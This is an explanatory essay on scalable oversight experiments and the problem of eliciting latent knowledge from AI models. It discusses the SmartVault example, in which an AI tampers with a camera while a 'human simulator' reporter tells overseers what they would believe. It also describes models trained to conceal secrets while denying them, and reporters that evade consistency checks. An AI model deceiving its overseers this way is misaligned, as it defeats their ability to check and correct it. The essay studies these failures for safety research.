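# Whether knowledge-gap oversight experiments test eliciting latent knowledge

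## Two research programmes and the doubt that connects them

A knowledge-gap experiment is a study in which researchers give an AI model information that its overseer lacks, keep a record of the right answer, and measure how often the overseer still arrives at it. The overseer is the person or weaker model that has to judge the stronger model's answers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) comes from a more theoretical line of work. It is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot observe or check. Both programmes start from the same worry, that models will come to know more than the people in charge of them, and experimenters sometimes present their results as steps towards ELK. Whether they are depends a good deal on what sort of knowledge the model in the experiment had. (Writers in this field use "know" loosely: roughly, a model knows something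 if the information shapes its predictions or actions.)

### Why a model that knows more is hard to supervise

Oversight here means judging a model's outputs and acting on the judgment, most often by training the model further. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the model's internal weights so that it behaves more like those examples. In one widely used form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the ones they rated highly more frequent.

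All of this depends on the raters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reader could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. Raters can still score the assistant's output, and those scores still shape the model's behaviour. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

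A model can know more than its overseer because it has access to more data or because it can interpret their shared data better. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the first case with Neptune, whose existence astronomers had only inferred until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. For the second, they describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human. The human receives all the data but cannot interpret the laser readings, while the drone's AI forms a good estimate of the size and distance of the objects around it. An experimenter can create the first kind of advantage by withholding a page from the overseer, but the second kind is harder to create.

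Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep human judgment useful when models have either kind of advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines two methods that recur in the experiments. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't rely on which answer it defends. The case for debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who lies faces an equally capable opponent who has every reason to expose the lie.

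### Why researchers stage the problem, and how

Testing any such method requires scoring its results, which nobody could do for a truly superhuman model. Burns and colleagues keep true labels for scoring but acknowledge that such labels will not exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing a method for getting honest answers requires establishing both that an output is false and that the model knew better, since a wrong answer could otherwise reflect ignorance. Researchers therefore build a small version of the problem in which they, unlike the overseer, have both pieces of information. An early template was Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching", which uses a model whose ability lies between that of a less skilled group of people and that of experts. The less skilled group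 tries to match the experts with the model's help, and researchers score the results against the experts' answers.

The simplest way to create a knowledge gap is to hide a text from the overseer. Michael and colleagues took hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and let the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. The debaters (mostly competitive student debaters standing in for future AIs) could write up to 750 characters a turn. Up to 250 of these could be verbatim quotation, which was highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. Each round could therefore expose at most about 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories are fiction, the judge could hardly guess the answers from general knowledge, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five points of even odds. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful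 Answers*, used the same method with language models as debaters and added a tool that checks each quotation against the text. Researchers call this arrangement an information asymmetry. It is clean because it leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but it is also narrow. Kenton and colleagues object that future models will probably exceed humans in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to documents, so a hidden text alone cannot show everything debate is supposed to do.

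Other researchers train a fact into the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that use a piece of information while denying that they have it. Their "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another model gives advice that fits a user of one gender but says, when asked, that it does not know the user's gender. A small language model acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret using various extraction techniques. Because the researchers chose the secret, they can easily check the guess. Casademunt and colleagues worry that such artificial secrets may not represent dishonesty that arises in ordinary training well, so they study Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics.

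The techniques in these studies fall into two groups by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, for instance by writing the first words of a confession and letting the model continue. White-box methods also read its activations, the numbers it computes internally between input and output. A common white-box tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Probes appeal to overseers because they do not rely on the model to disclose what it knows. But training a probe this way requires labels, and overseers lack labels for the things they cannot check.

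The third route leaves everything in view and pairs a strong model with a weaker overseer. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct answers, then fine-tuned a much larger model on the small one's error-prone labels, and finally trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

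$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model reaches 70% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80%, the figure is 0.5. If the student only copied its teacher, mistakes included, the figure would be 0. The weak model is the teacher in this setup, but it is the judge in debate experiments of this type. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue before less capable models and before human non-experts, with no privileged text on either side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and let the judge see the problem and the proposed solution. These designs come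 closer to the drone example. Their weakness, according to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is that a weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all, and the gap between two of today's models may not resemble the gap between a person and a superhuman model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and set it out at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research organisation. ARC then ran a prize contest that drew 197 proposals, but the problem is still open.

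Their running example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another program uses the predictions to choose actions whose footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the camera so that the screen keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the model must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, but the overseer sees only a diamond. A solution to ELK would be a way to train the model to answer "no" when the overseer asks, after such a theft, whether the diamond is still in the room.

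Rewarding correct answers on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, does not ensure honesty on the rest, because a model that answers whatever the overseer would believe (a human simulator) would earn the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues have since proved more generally that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. ARC saw the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

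The experimental programme uses ELK's name and shares some of its aims. Burns and colleagues describe their set-up as a "general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". The Taboo model first appeared in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Christiano and colleagues, however, considered debate as a possible remedy and concluded that it would not address ELK even if its other problems could be overcome. Their conclusion concerns debate as a solution, so experiments on debate could still measure something that matters to ELK. That possibility needs examining.

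### The doubt

If a model has read a story that its judge has not, and the judge asks who betrayed the captain, the model can quote the decisive line. A model that has learned to predict French text may have nothing similar to quote about a writer's tone. It uses the connotations of words to predict what comes next, so in some sense it has information about whether the writer sounds angry or sad. But perhaps nobody ever wrote "this writer is sad" beside the sentence, and whatever the model has inferred about the tone may exist only as a pattern of activations.

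The phrase "decisive line" makes the first case sound a little simpler than it was. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, so that a debater could not win with a single quotation. Their judges had to piece together several excerpts and weigh rival readings of them. Still, each excerpt was in the story, and the debaters' job was to find it and argue about it. That makes the fact a stated fact, one the model has seen in words and could repeat. The tone of the French sentence may be implicit knowledge, which is information that affects what a model does even though the model has never seen it stated. Elasky and colleagues see a related problem within debate research, where part of the benefit with hidden passages may come from retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from improving the judge's checking.

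The French example is from Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, which asks whether a model with such information will tell us what it knows. In the comments under the post, Christiano raises the possibility that even a willing model could fail, because it might not know how to talk about tone or how to turn its internal beliefs about tone into a description. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for oversight in general, since most oversight methods depend on AIs explaining themselves and some reasons for an action may have no short description in language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a design in which the model must state the hidden variables it relies on, but limits the benefit to beliefs that the model can put into words.

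The knowledge that ELK concerns can still be expressed in words. Christiano and colleagues confine themselves to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, and "no, the diamond is gone" is as easy to say as the name of the captain's betrayer. But no sentence in the camera model's input or training already contains the answer. The model has to translate its own representation of the room into the overseer's word "diamond", and training may or may not have taught it to do that when asked. A model that is given a story can skip this step because the story already puts the facts into words.

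The method of making the gap also does not settle which side of the contrast an experiment falls on. The word "gold" never appears in the Taboo model's training conversations, so the model has to infer its secret from the hints. But "gold" is an ordinary English word that the underlying model had already learned, and hinting at it for hundreds of conversations is close to practising the translation. Weak-to-strong experiments are similarly ambiguous. Burns and colleagues caution that their strong models learned from human text that already displays the abilities in question, and that superhuman knowledge "might be more latent" and therefore harder to draw out.

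To show that it tests ELK, a knowledge-gap experiment would have to meet four conditions. First, the model would have to use the information for some other purpose, such as prediction, so that there is reason to credit it with knowing. Second, it should have no statement of the answer to repeat. Third, the training should not have rewarded correct answers to the questions that count, because in the real case no overseer could supply them, yet somebody must be able to mark those answers afterwards, as bilingual speakers can in the French example. Fourth, and most important, the result should differ between a model that reports what it has worked out and one that answers as its overseer would. An experiment that a model can pass by finding a sentence and being willing to repeat it measures disclosure instead. Its results could still carry over to ELK, but only with separate evidence that the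 method used to elicit the sentence also works when there is no sentence to find.

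## What makes eliciting latent knowledge hard

The camera and the diamond come from a thought experiment that Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault. An AI operates the vault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices, to keep the diamond safe from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the devices. Many of the plans that would stop a clever thief are too complicated for any person to follow, so the owner has to rely on them without being able to check each step.

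### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The AI's central component is the predictor, a model that forecasts the camera's footage for a possible sequence of actions. People rate how good the forecast footage looks, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions that this second model rates highest. Nothing in this setup rules out a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture of it in front of the lens. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect that sophisticated enough plans could get around those too. They would also rather the owner didn't have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

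Their alternative is to ask the model. They attach a second output, called the reporter, to the computation the predictor uses to work out what will happen in the room. The reporter takes a question such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" and can draw on whatever the predictor has worked out. The overseer can train the reporter only on questions that people are able to answer. So a weak AI runs the vault for a while, using plans simple enough to follow on video. Any attempt it makes to tamper with the camera is clumsy enough that everyone notices. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The overseer hopes the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the most natural way to answer may be to put the predictor's understanding into words.

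To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. A variable might be the voltage on a wire or whatever occupies a certain point in space. The predictor fixes the variables it can observe, computes probabilities for the rest, and reads off the future footage. The overseer reasons with a different Bayes net, which has variables like "where the diamond is". Real networks and people are messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a training method should at least work in the simple case, and that they don't expect the mess to make honesty any easier.

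Two different reporters fit the training data. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the overseer's. If the predictor tracks what is at every point (x, y, z), the translator finds the points that contain diamond, checks whether they lie inside the vault, and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses almost none of the predictor's variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone, and gives that as its answer.

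Suppose the overseer labels 1,000 training questions and gets every one right. Both reporters match all the labels, the direct translator because the labels are true and the human simulator because they are what the overseer believed. Now suppose the stronger AI runs the vault and, on 100 occasions, lets the diamond be taken and tampers with the camera so well that no person could tell. When the overseer asks each time whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and scores 100 out of 100, while the human simulator answers "yes" and scores 0. Another 1,000 easy questions, however carefully chosen, would not separate the two reporters, because both would answer them all correctly.

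This is the problem of generalisation, because the training does not settle which reporter the overseer ends up with. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody can give a good reason why training wouldn't find the human simulator, but they don't claim that it would. They use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it goes wrong. One coherent failure is enough to reject the method. They are this strict because methods that depend on AI being no smarter than people could stop working with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it will fail on the models people actually train.

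The breaker can count a wrong answer only if the model understood the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knew the correct one. The best sign that the model knew is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event didn't happen.

### Why better labels may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to collect correct labels for cases that would fool an onlooker. A trusted person could run the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then report what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An onlooker thinks of three others, finds no sign of their use, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the onlooker gives the wrong answer in this case, while the direct translator gives the right one.

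But a reporter could also imitate a more thorough person who checks for all 100 flaws. This improved human simulator would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would still fail if the AI exploited a physical effect in the transistors that no human understands.

The next step is to use debate or similar methods to improve people's understanding. Christiano and colleagues rejected debate as a solution because the human simulator could also imitate the better-informed overseer, and would give misleading answers whenever the predictor had information that the overseer still lacked.

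Christiano and colleagues think such a gap could survive all that help because gradient descent (which adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors) may acquire some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. They give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This is only a plausibility argument, and they accept that their counterexample would fail if someone showed that people with assistants could learn anything gradient descent can.

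A more radical option, called imitative generalisation, is to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them predict the footage best, and then have people reason with the changed model. But the best model for predicting footage may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted it could forecast every frame without knowing where in the model to look for the diamond.

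### Ontology mismatch

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between two such sets, and ontology identification is the task of working out how they correspond. Ontology identification is a separate difficulty from generalisation, since even an honest reporter would have to find out which of the predictor's internal states correspond to "the diamond is in the room".

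Christiano and colleagues use an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead. They imagine a predictor that works by applying these rules to individual cells. The people in this universe see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. From the changing counts, they have come to believe in various objects, such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally.

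Suppose someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place at step 30. Nothing in the predictor is labeled "D". The direct translator has to identify the pattern of cells that people mean by "D", search for it in each history to which the predictor assigns some probability, and add up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator converts each history into counts and works out what people would infer from them. Both reporters give an answer about Ds, so the overseer can't tell from the wording how the reporter arrived at it.

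The mismatches between cells and objects and between atoms and solid bodies are tidy, but Christiano and colleagues think real mismatches are more likely to be messy. For example, an AI might forecast social trends from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. In 2021 they thought it possible that large language models reason mostly in human concepts, but also possible that some of their reasoning is alien and has no short explanation.

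Sometimes the overseer's concept is faulty. For example, an AI might know about flu viruses while its overseer blames illness on miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the reporter should probably say there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern the overseer has in mind. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should probably say there was none. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a method for getting such a case wrong, because the right answer is unclear.

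How hard the translation is depends on what networks are like inside. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes a linear translation, in which fixed weighted sums of the model's features give the human's features. If people can use that translation to understand the model, the ambiguity in their feedback disappears. This assumption is far from the worst case, in which the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself. The easiest case Christiano and colleagues consider is a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room. A researcher could read that neuron after checking that it doesn't represent whether a person thinks the diamond is there.

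### Why penalties on the reporter can fail

A complicated translation also makes the generalisation problem worse. Since the two reporters match the labels equally well, the overseer might add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda R$$

Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ measures disagreement with the labels, $R$ is a regulariser, meaning a penalty on some other feature of the reporter, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. When two reporters fit the labels equally well, training favours the one with the smaller $R$, so the task is to find a penalty that is reliably smaller for the direct translator.

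Penalizing complexity may favor the direct translator when the predictor is small but the human simulator when it is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The translator needs only definitions of the overseer's concepts in the predictor's terms, but those definitions may grow with the predictor. As an invented example, suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million parameters, and the definitions take one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor. With 100 million variables, the translator needs 100,000 parameters, so the penalty favors it. With 10 billion variables, it needs 10 million, so the penalty favors the simulator, and raising $\lambda$ would only strengthen that preference. This could happen in the Game of Life, where a definition of a very large object has to specify every cell, while the rules for how people expect the object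 to behave needn't grow nearly as fast.

A penalty on computing time could favor the translator, because the simulator must reason through the overseer's picture of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. However, if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, the translator needs a lot of computation just to collect the answer, and the simulator's task is no harder than before. The penalty would favor the translator if training included questions that take a great deal of reasoning to answer from the footage but little computation to look up. Breaking a code would take enough reasoning, but it may well be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this approach more hopeful than most, since they can't rule out that somebody will come up with the right questions.

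Another penalty favors reporters that can answer early in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the theft before the final footage, so a reporter that answers from the theft itself can stop earlier than one that depends on what people will see. The counterexample is a very competent robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the overseer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter penalized for answering late can report at that point that the diamond is safe.

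The direct translator is also specific to one predictor. It would produce gibberish if connected to any other, whereas a human simulator needs only the footage and so works with all of them. The overseer could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can escape this penalty by checking whether it is connected to the predictor it was trained with and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is simple if the predictor, however large, follows from a short description, as a simulation of physics might.

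Consistency checks compare the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the predictor knows that an innocent-looking action helps to corrupt the camera, but the overseer doesn't. After this action, the predictor gives the diamond a 50% chance of looking safe, almost all of it because of tampering. The overseer sees no reason to favour tampering over a successful defence as the explanation, so a human simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. An overseer who looked at enough cases could notice this pattern. But a dishonest reporter could alter some of its answers to hide it, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would often take less computation than direct translation, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

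Outside contributors ran into similar obstacles. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* record 32 prizes for proposals that survived every counterexample published up to then, along with new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two worlds produce identical footage but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator doesn't. But a human simulator can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories the overseer would find believable, so that its answers vary without tracking the truth.

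Other entrants proposed training the reporter to imitate a series of increasingly careful overseers, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate one very careful overseer who still misses some tampering. Telling the reporter which overseer produced each label could prevent that. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter may then learn how the training data was produced, and behave badly when asked for a level of care that the data never contained. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models, and the same objection applies. It conditions the model on the quality of the oversight during training, to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator in deployment.

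ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the features that make a case hard: the predictor must be far larger than the human model, translation must be both complicated and slow, and imitating people must take little computation. ARC grants that such cases may never arise in practice, but suspects that better data alone can't solve ELK and that training will have to take account of the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers. If Christiano and colleagues had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. This would work as long as at least one reporter detects each problem.

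### A formal version of the generalisation problem

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utilities that score them. Arrows into a decision come from the things the agent can see when it chooses. In their example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but don't mention sunshine, which influences these measurements.

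A variable is observable at a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision, and latent otherwise. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions, whether or not the AI can observe them. For example, if the developers have no measurement of sunshine, the training score can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

Friedl and colleagues then distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y$ really has the value $y$. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

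$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every value } \hat{y}$$

$\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's own model of the world, and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what it observes when it answers. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. In suitable environments, honesty and truth coincide for an agent that is capable enough and sees enough to identify the right answer. So rewarding true answers could teach honesty wherever somebody can recognise the truth.

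Their main results are about agents that are "robustly capable" on a set of distributions, meaning that the agents follow the best-scoring policy under every distribution in the set. A distribution here is a version of the environment with particular probabilities, such as the weather in a hotter country or a station with a jammed wind gauge. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Since the evaluator may not be a person, they call the human simulator an evaluation simulator.

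By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is robustly capable by the training score is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given the agent's information, the answer most likely to be true differs from the evaluator's most likely verdict for some question under some training distribution. The evaluator's wrong answer to that question scores best, so a robustly capable agent gives it. Suppose the overseer in the SmartVault mislabels 10 of the 1,000 training questions, always because the thief used a mirror. The human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 990. If the ten errors had been random, neither reporter could have predicted them, so neither would have gained an advantage.

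The theorem is also limited to diagrams with one decision and one utility. The best policy must change with the environment's probabilities, and the answer must not affect the score by first changing something else in the environment. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams that meet these conditions. It wouldn't cover an AI whose answers altered the thieves' behaviour and, as a result, its own score.

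Theorem 5.2 deals with an overseer who makes no mistakes in training, as in the original 1,000 questions. It has four conditions:

- The training distributions are only some of the possible ones.
- The training score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make one on at least one other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

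Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator, which agrees with the evaluator everywhere, instead of an honest agent. The proof uses the fact that wherever the evaluator is right, agreeing with it is the same policy as telling the truth. The simulator is therefore robustly capable on the training distributions. Indifference then means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent.

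Much of the conclusion is already assumed in that last condition. The theorem shows only that developers with no reason to expect one reporter over the other can't rule out a score of 0 out of 100 on the tampering cases. It doesn't give the probability of that score. If the developers knew that their method favoured the direct translator, as it would with a good regulariser, the theorem wouldn't apply.

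The abstract's broader claim, about every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, goes beyond the theorem. Two agents can behave identically throughout training and still differ in how easily gradient descent finds them, so a method that scores only behaviour may still favour one of them. Experiments on generalisation can provide evidence about which one it favours in real networks.

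### What the theorems set aside

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment, and that developers and agent share a language in which every question refers to exactly one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch. Their definition of honesty depends on this assumption because it compares the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to different values of $Y$, and a model without the variable $Y$ assigns none. When people in the Game of Life ask about a D, a predictor that has only cells doesn't yet have an honest answer in this sense. The theorems therefore concern only generalisation, and they show that the generalisation problem would remain even if the AI and overseer had exactly the same concepts. An experiment that uses facts in ordinary words could in principle test for this problem, provided that the overseer's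 beliefs are true in training but false in the test.

Nobody knows how much of the difficulty of ELK comes from finding the correspondence between two models of the world. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were "very uncertain about whether ontology identification represents 50% or 5%" of the remaining difficulty. By ontology identification they meant the whole task of getting an honest reporter for a predictor that reasons in an unfamiliar but fairly simple way. That task includes the choice between the two reporters, so the percentages don't separate generalisation from ontology mismatch.

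Christiano and colleagues see the other part of the difficulty as learned optimisation, where the predictor itself trains or searches with further models. For instance, it might train a small model of how the unfamiliar objects filling a room move. That inner model could hold knowledge of its own, and the reporter would have to solve ELK again to extract it. Christiano and colleagues had little idea how hard this would be. It might be straightforward once somebody had solved ontology identification, or it might contain most of the problem.

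## Kinds of knowledge a model can hold

A debater that has read a story and a predictor that has inferred that a theft occurred both know something their overseer doesn't. The debater's knowledge is already in sentences, unlike the predictor's, and many cases fall between these two. Three questions help classify them: could the model quote what it knows, would the overseer understand it if told, and could the overseer then check it?

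| Kind of knowledge | Could the model quote it? | Would the overseer understand it? | Could the overseer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Yes, word for word | Yes | Yes, given the page |
| A fact stated in training data | Usually, but sometimes it can't produce the fact | Yes | Yes, by looking it up |
| A fact that training data implies but never states | No, though it may be able to name it | Yes | Yes, by collecting the data and redoing the inference |
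| A discrimination the model uses but has not learned to describe | No | Usually, once somebody finds the words | Sometimes, by a separate measurement |
| Knowledge in concepts humans lack | No | The conclusion perhaps, the grounds probably not | Only through its consequences |

Text in the prompt and statements in training data are stated facts. The other three kinds are implicit knowledge. The table classifies how a model holds a piece of information, so the same fact can be of different kinds for different models. For example, the distance to a wall is prompt text for a model given a surveyor's report, but an undescribed discrimination for a drone that only steers around the wall.

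### Seeing more and interpreting better

The table doesn't show why the model has an advantage over its overseer. The model may have access to more observations, as Galle did with his telescope, or interpret observations better, as the drone does. Astronomers had used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to estimate Neptune's position, and Galle's observation corrected the estimate by one degree. In Friedl and colleagues' diagrams, the telescope adds an arrow into Galle's decision.

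Galle's advantage was easy to pass on. He could say where Neptune was, any astronomer would have understood him, and anyone who borrowed the telescope could have checked. A debater who can read a story that the judge can't see has the same sort of advantage, and loses it once the judge can read the story too.

In the drone example, the human and the AI receive the same camera and lidar (laser-ranging) feeds, but the AI has a better model of what produces the readings, so giving the human a better instrument would not help. Friedl and colleagues mention another possible advantage, having more computing power or better mathematics to apply to the same model of the world, but they set it aside.

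The drone's training determines whether it could describe what it knows. A drone that has learned to report distances in metres already has a way to report how far away a wall is, but one that has only learned to avoid collisions may encode the wall in whatever form is useful for steering, without linking it to the word "wall". A person would still understand "there's a wall four metres ahead" and could check it with a tape measure. The collision-avoiding drone is therefore a promising subject for an experiment, because researchers could check its answers even though the overseer could not.

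### Evidence in the prompt is not yet an answer

A model can easily use a fact written in its prompt, but it can fail to infer a fact even when the prompt contains all the evidence for it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The prompt gave up to 200 examples, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney, and the model then had to answer questions that depended on which city it was, without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-3.5 could presumably have repeated any one of the distances, but it essentially failed on this task and two others like it, and it did little or no better with 200 examples than with 10.

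The researchers had not tried to optimize this method, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary runs, so a current model might well succeed. The result still shows that, in experiments that hide a text from the judge, a debater can have the story without having worked out the answer. Researchers need to test for this separately before they blame a wrong verdict on the debate.

### Facts a model has read but cannot produce

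A model often can't repeat a fact that its training data stated, even when there is some trace of the fact inside it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what models hold and what they can state, using about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, which label an artist recorded for and who wrote a book. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, so many of them were probably in the models' training data.

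Their measure doesn't depend on a single answer. They take many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and count how often a correct candidate beats an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

A $K$ of 1 means that every correct candidate answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer or would say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, computed by a linear probe on the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score gives a higher $K$ than any external one.

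Their example question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates include two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Google's Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model to judge each candidate raised that to five, and the probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

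Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list.

That result is striking, but an overseer could not necessarily rely on a probe that ranks answers well. In the Volvo case, the top candidate, "Volvo Buses", scored 0.465, so an overseer who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six. Friedl and colleagues define the honest answer as simply the agent's best guess, so "Volvo Buses" might still count if the probe's score is treated as the agent's own probability. When the researchers used the probe to pick the best of 1,000 generated answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2%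 to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also inserted the true answer wherever the model had failed to generate it.

Whether knowledge counts as "hidden" also depends on which questions people have thought to ask. The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but the experiment tried only three. Asking "is this answer correct?" did better than the other two for every model and type of fact, and it accounts for much of why Llama's gap is so small. A better prompt might close more of the gap. The probe learned from around 2,000 other questions with known answers, mostly ones the model could answer correctly. Overseers can get such answers for questions about bus manufacturers, but not for the hard cases in ELK.

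### Facts that no document states

The main experiment in *Connecting the Dots* put the distances in the training data instead of the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 noisy distances and directions for each of five disguised cities, using only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training example named a disguised city or asked for its name. After training, the model named the city correctly 56% of the time. Asked to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the correct one. It answered both questions without writing out any intermediate reasoning.

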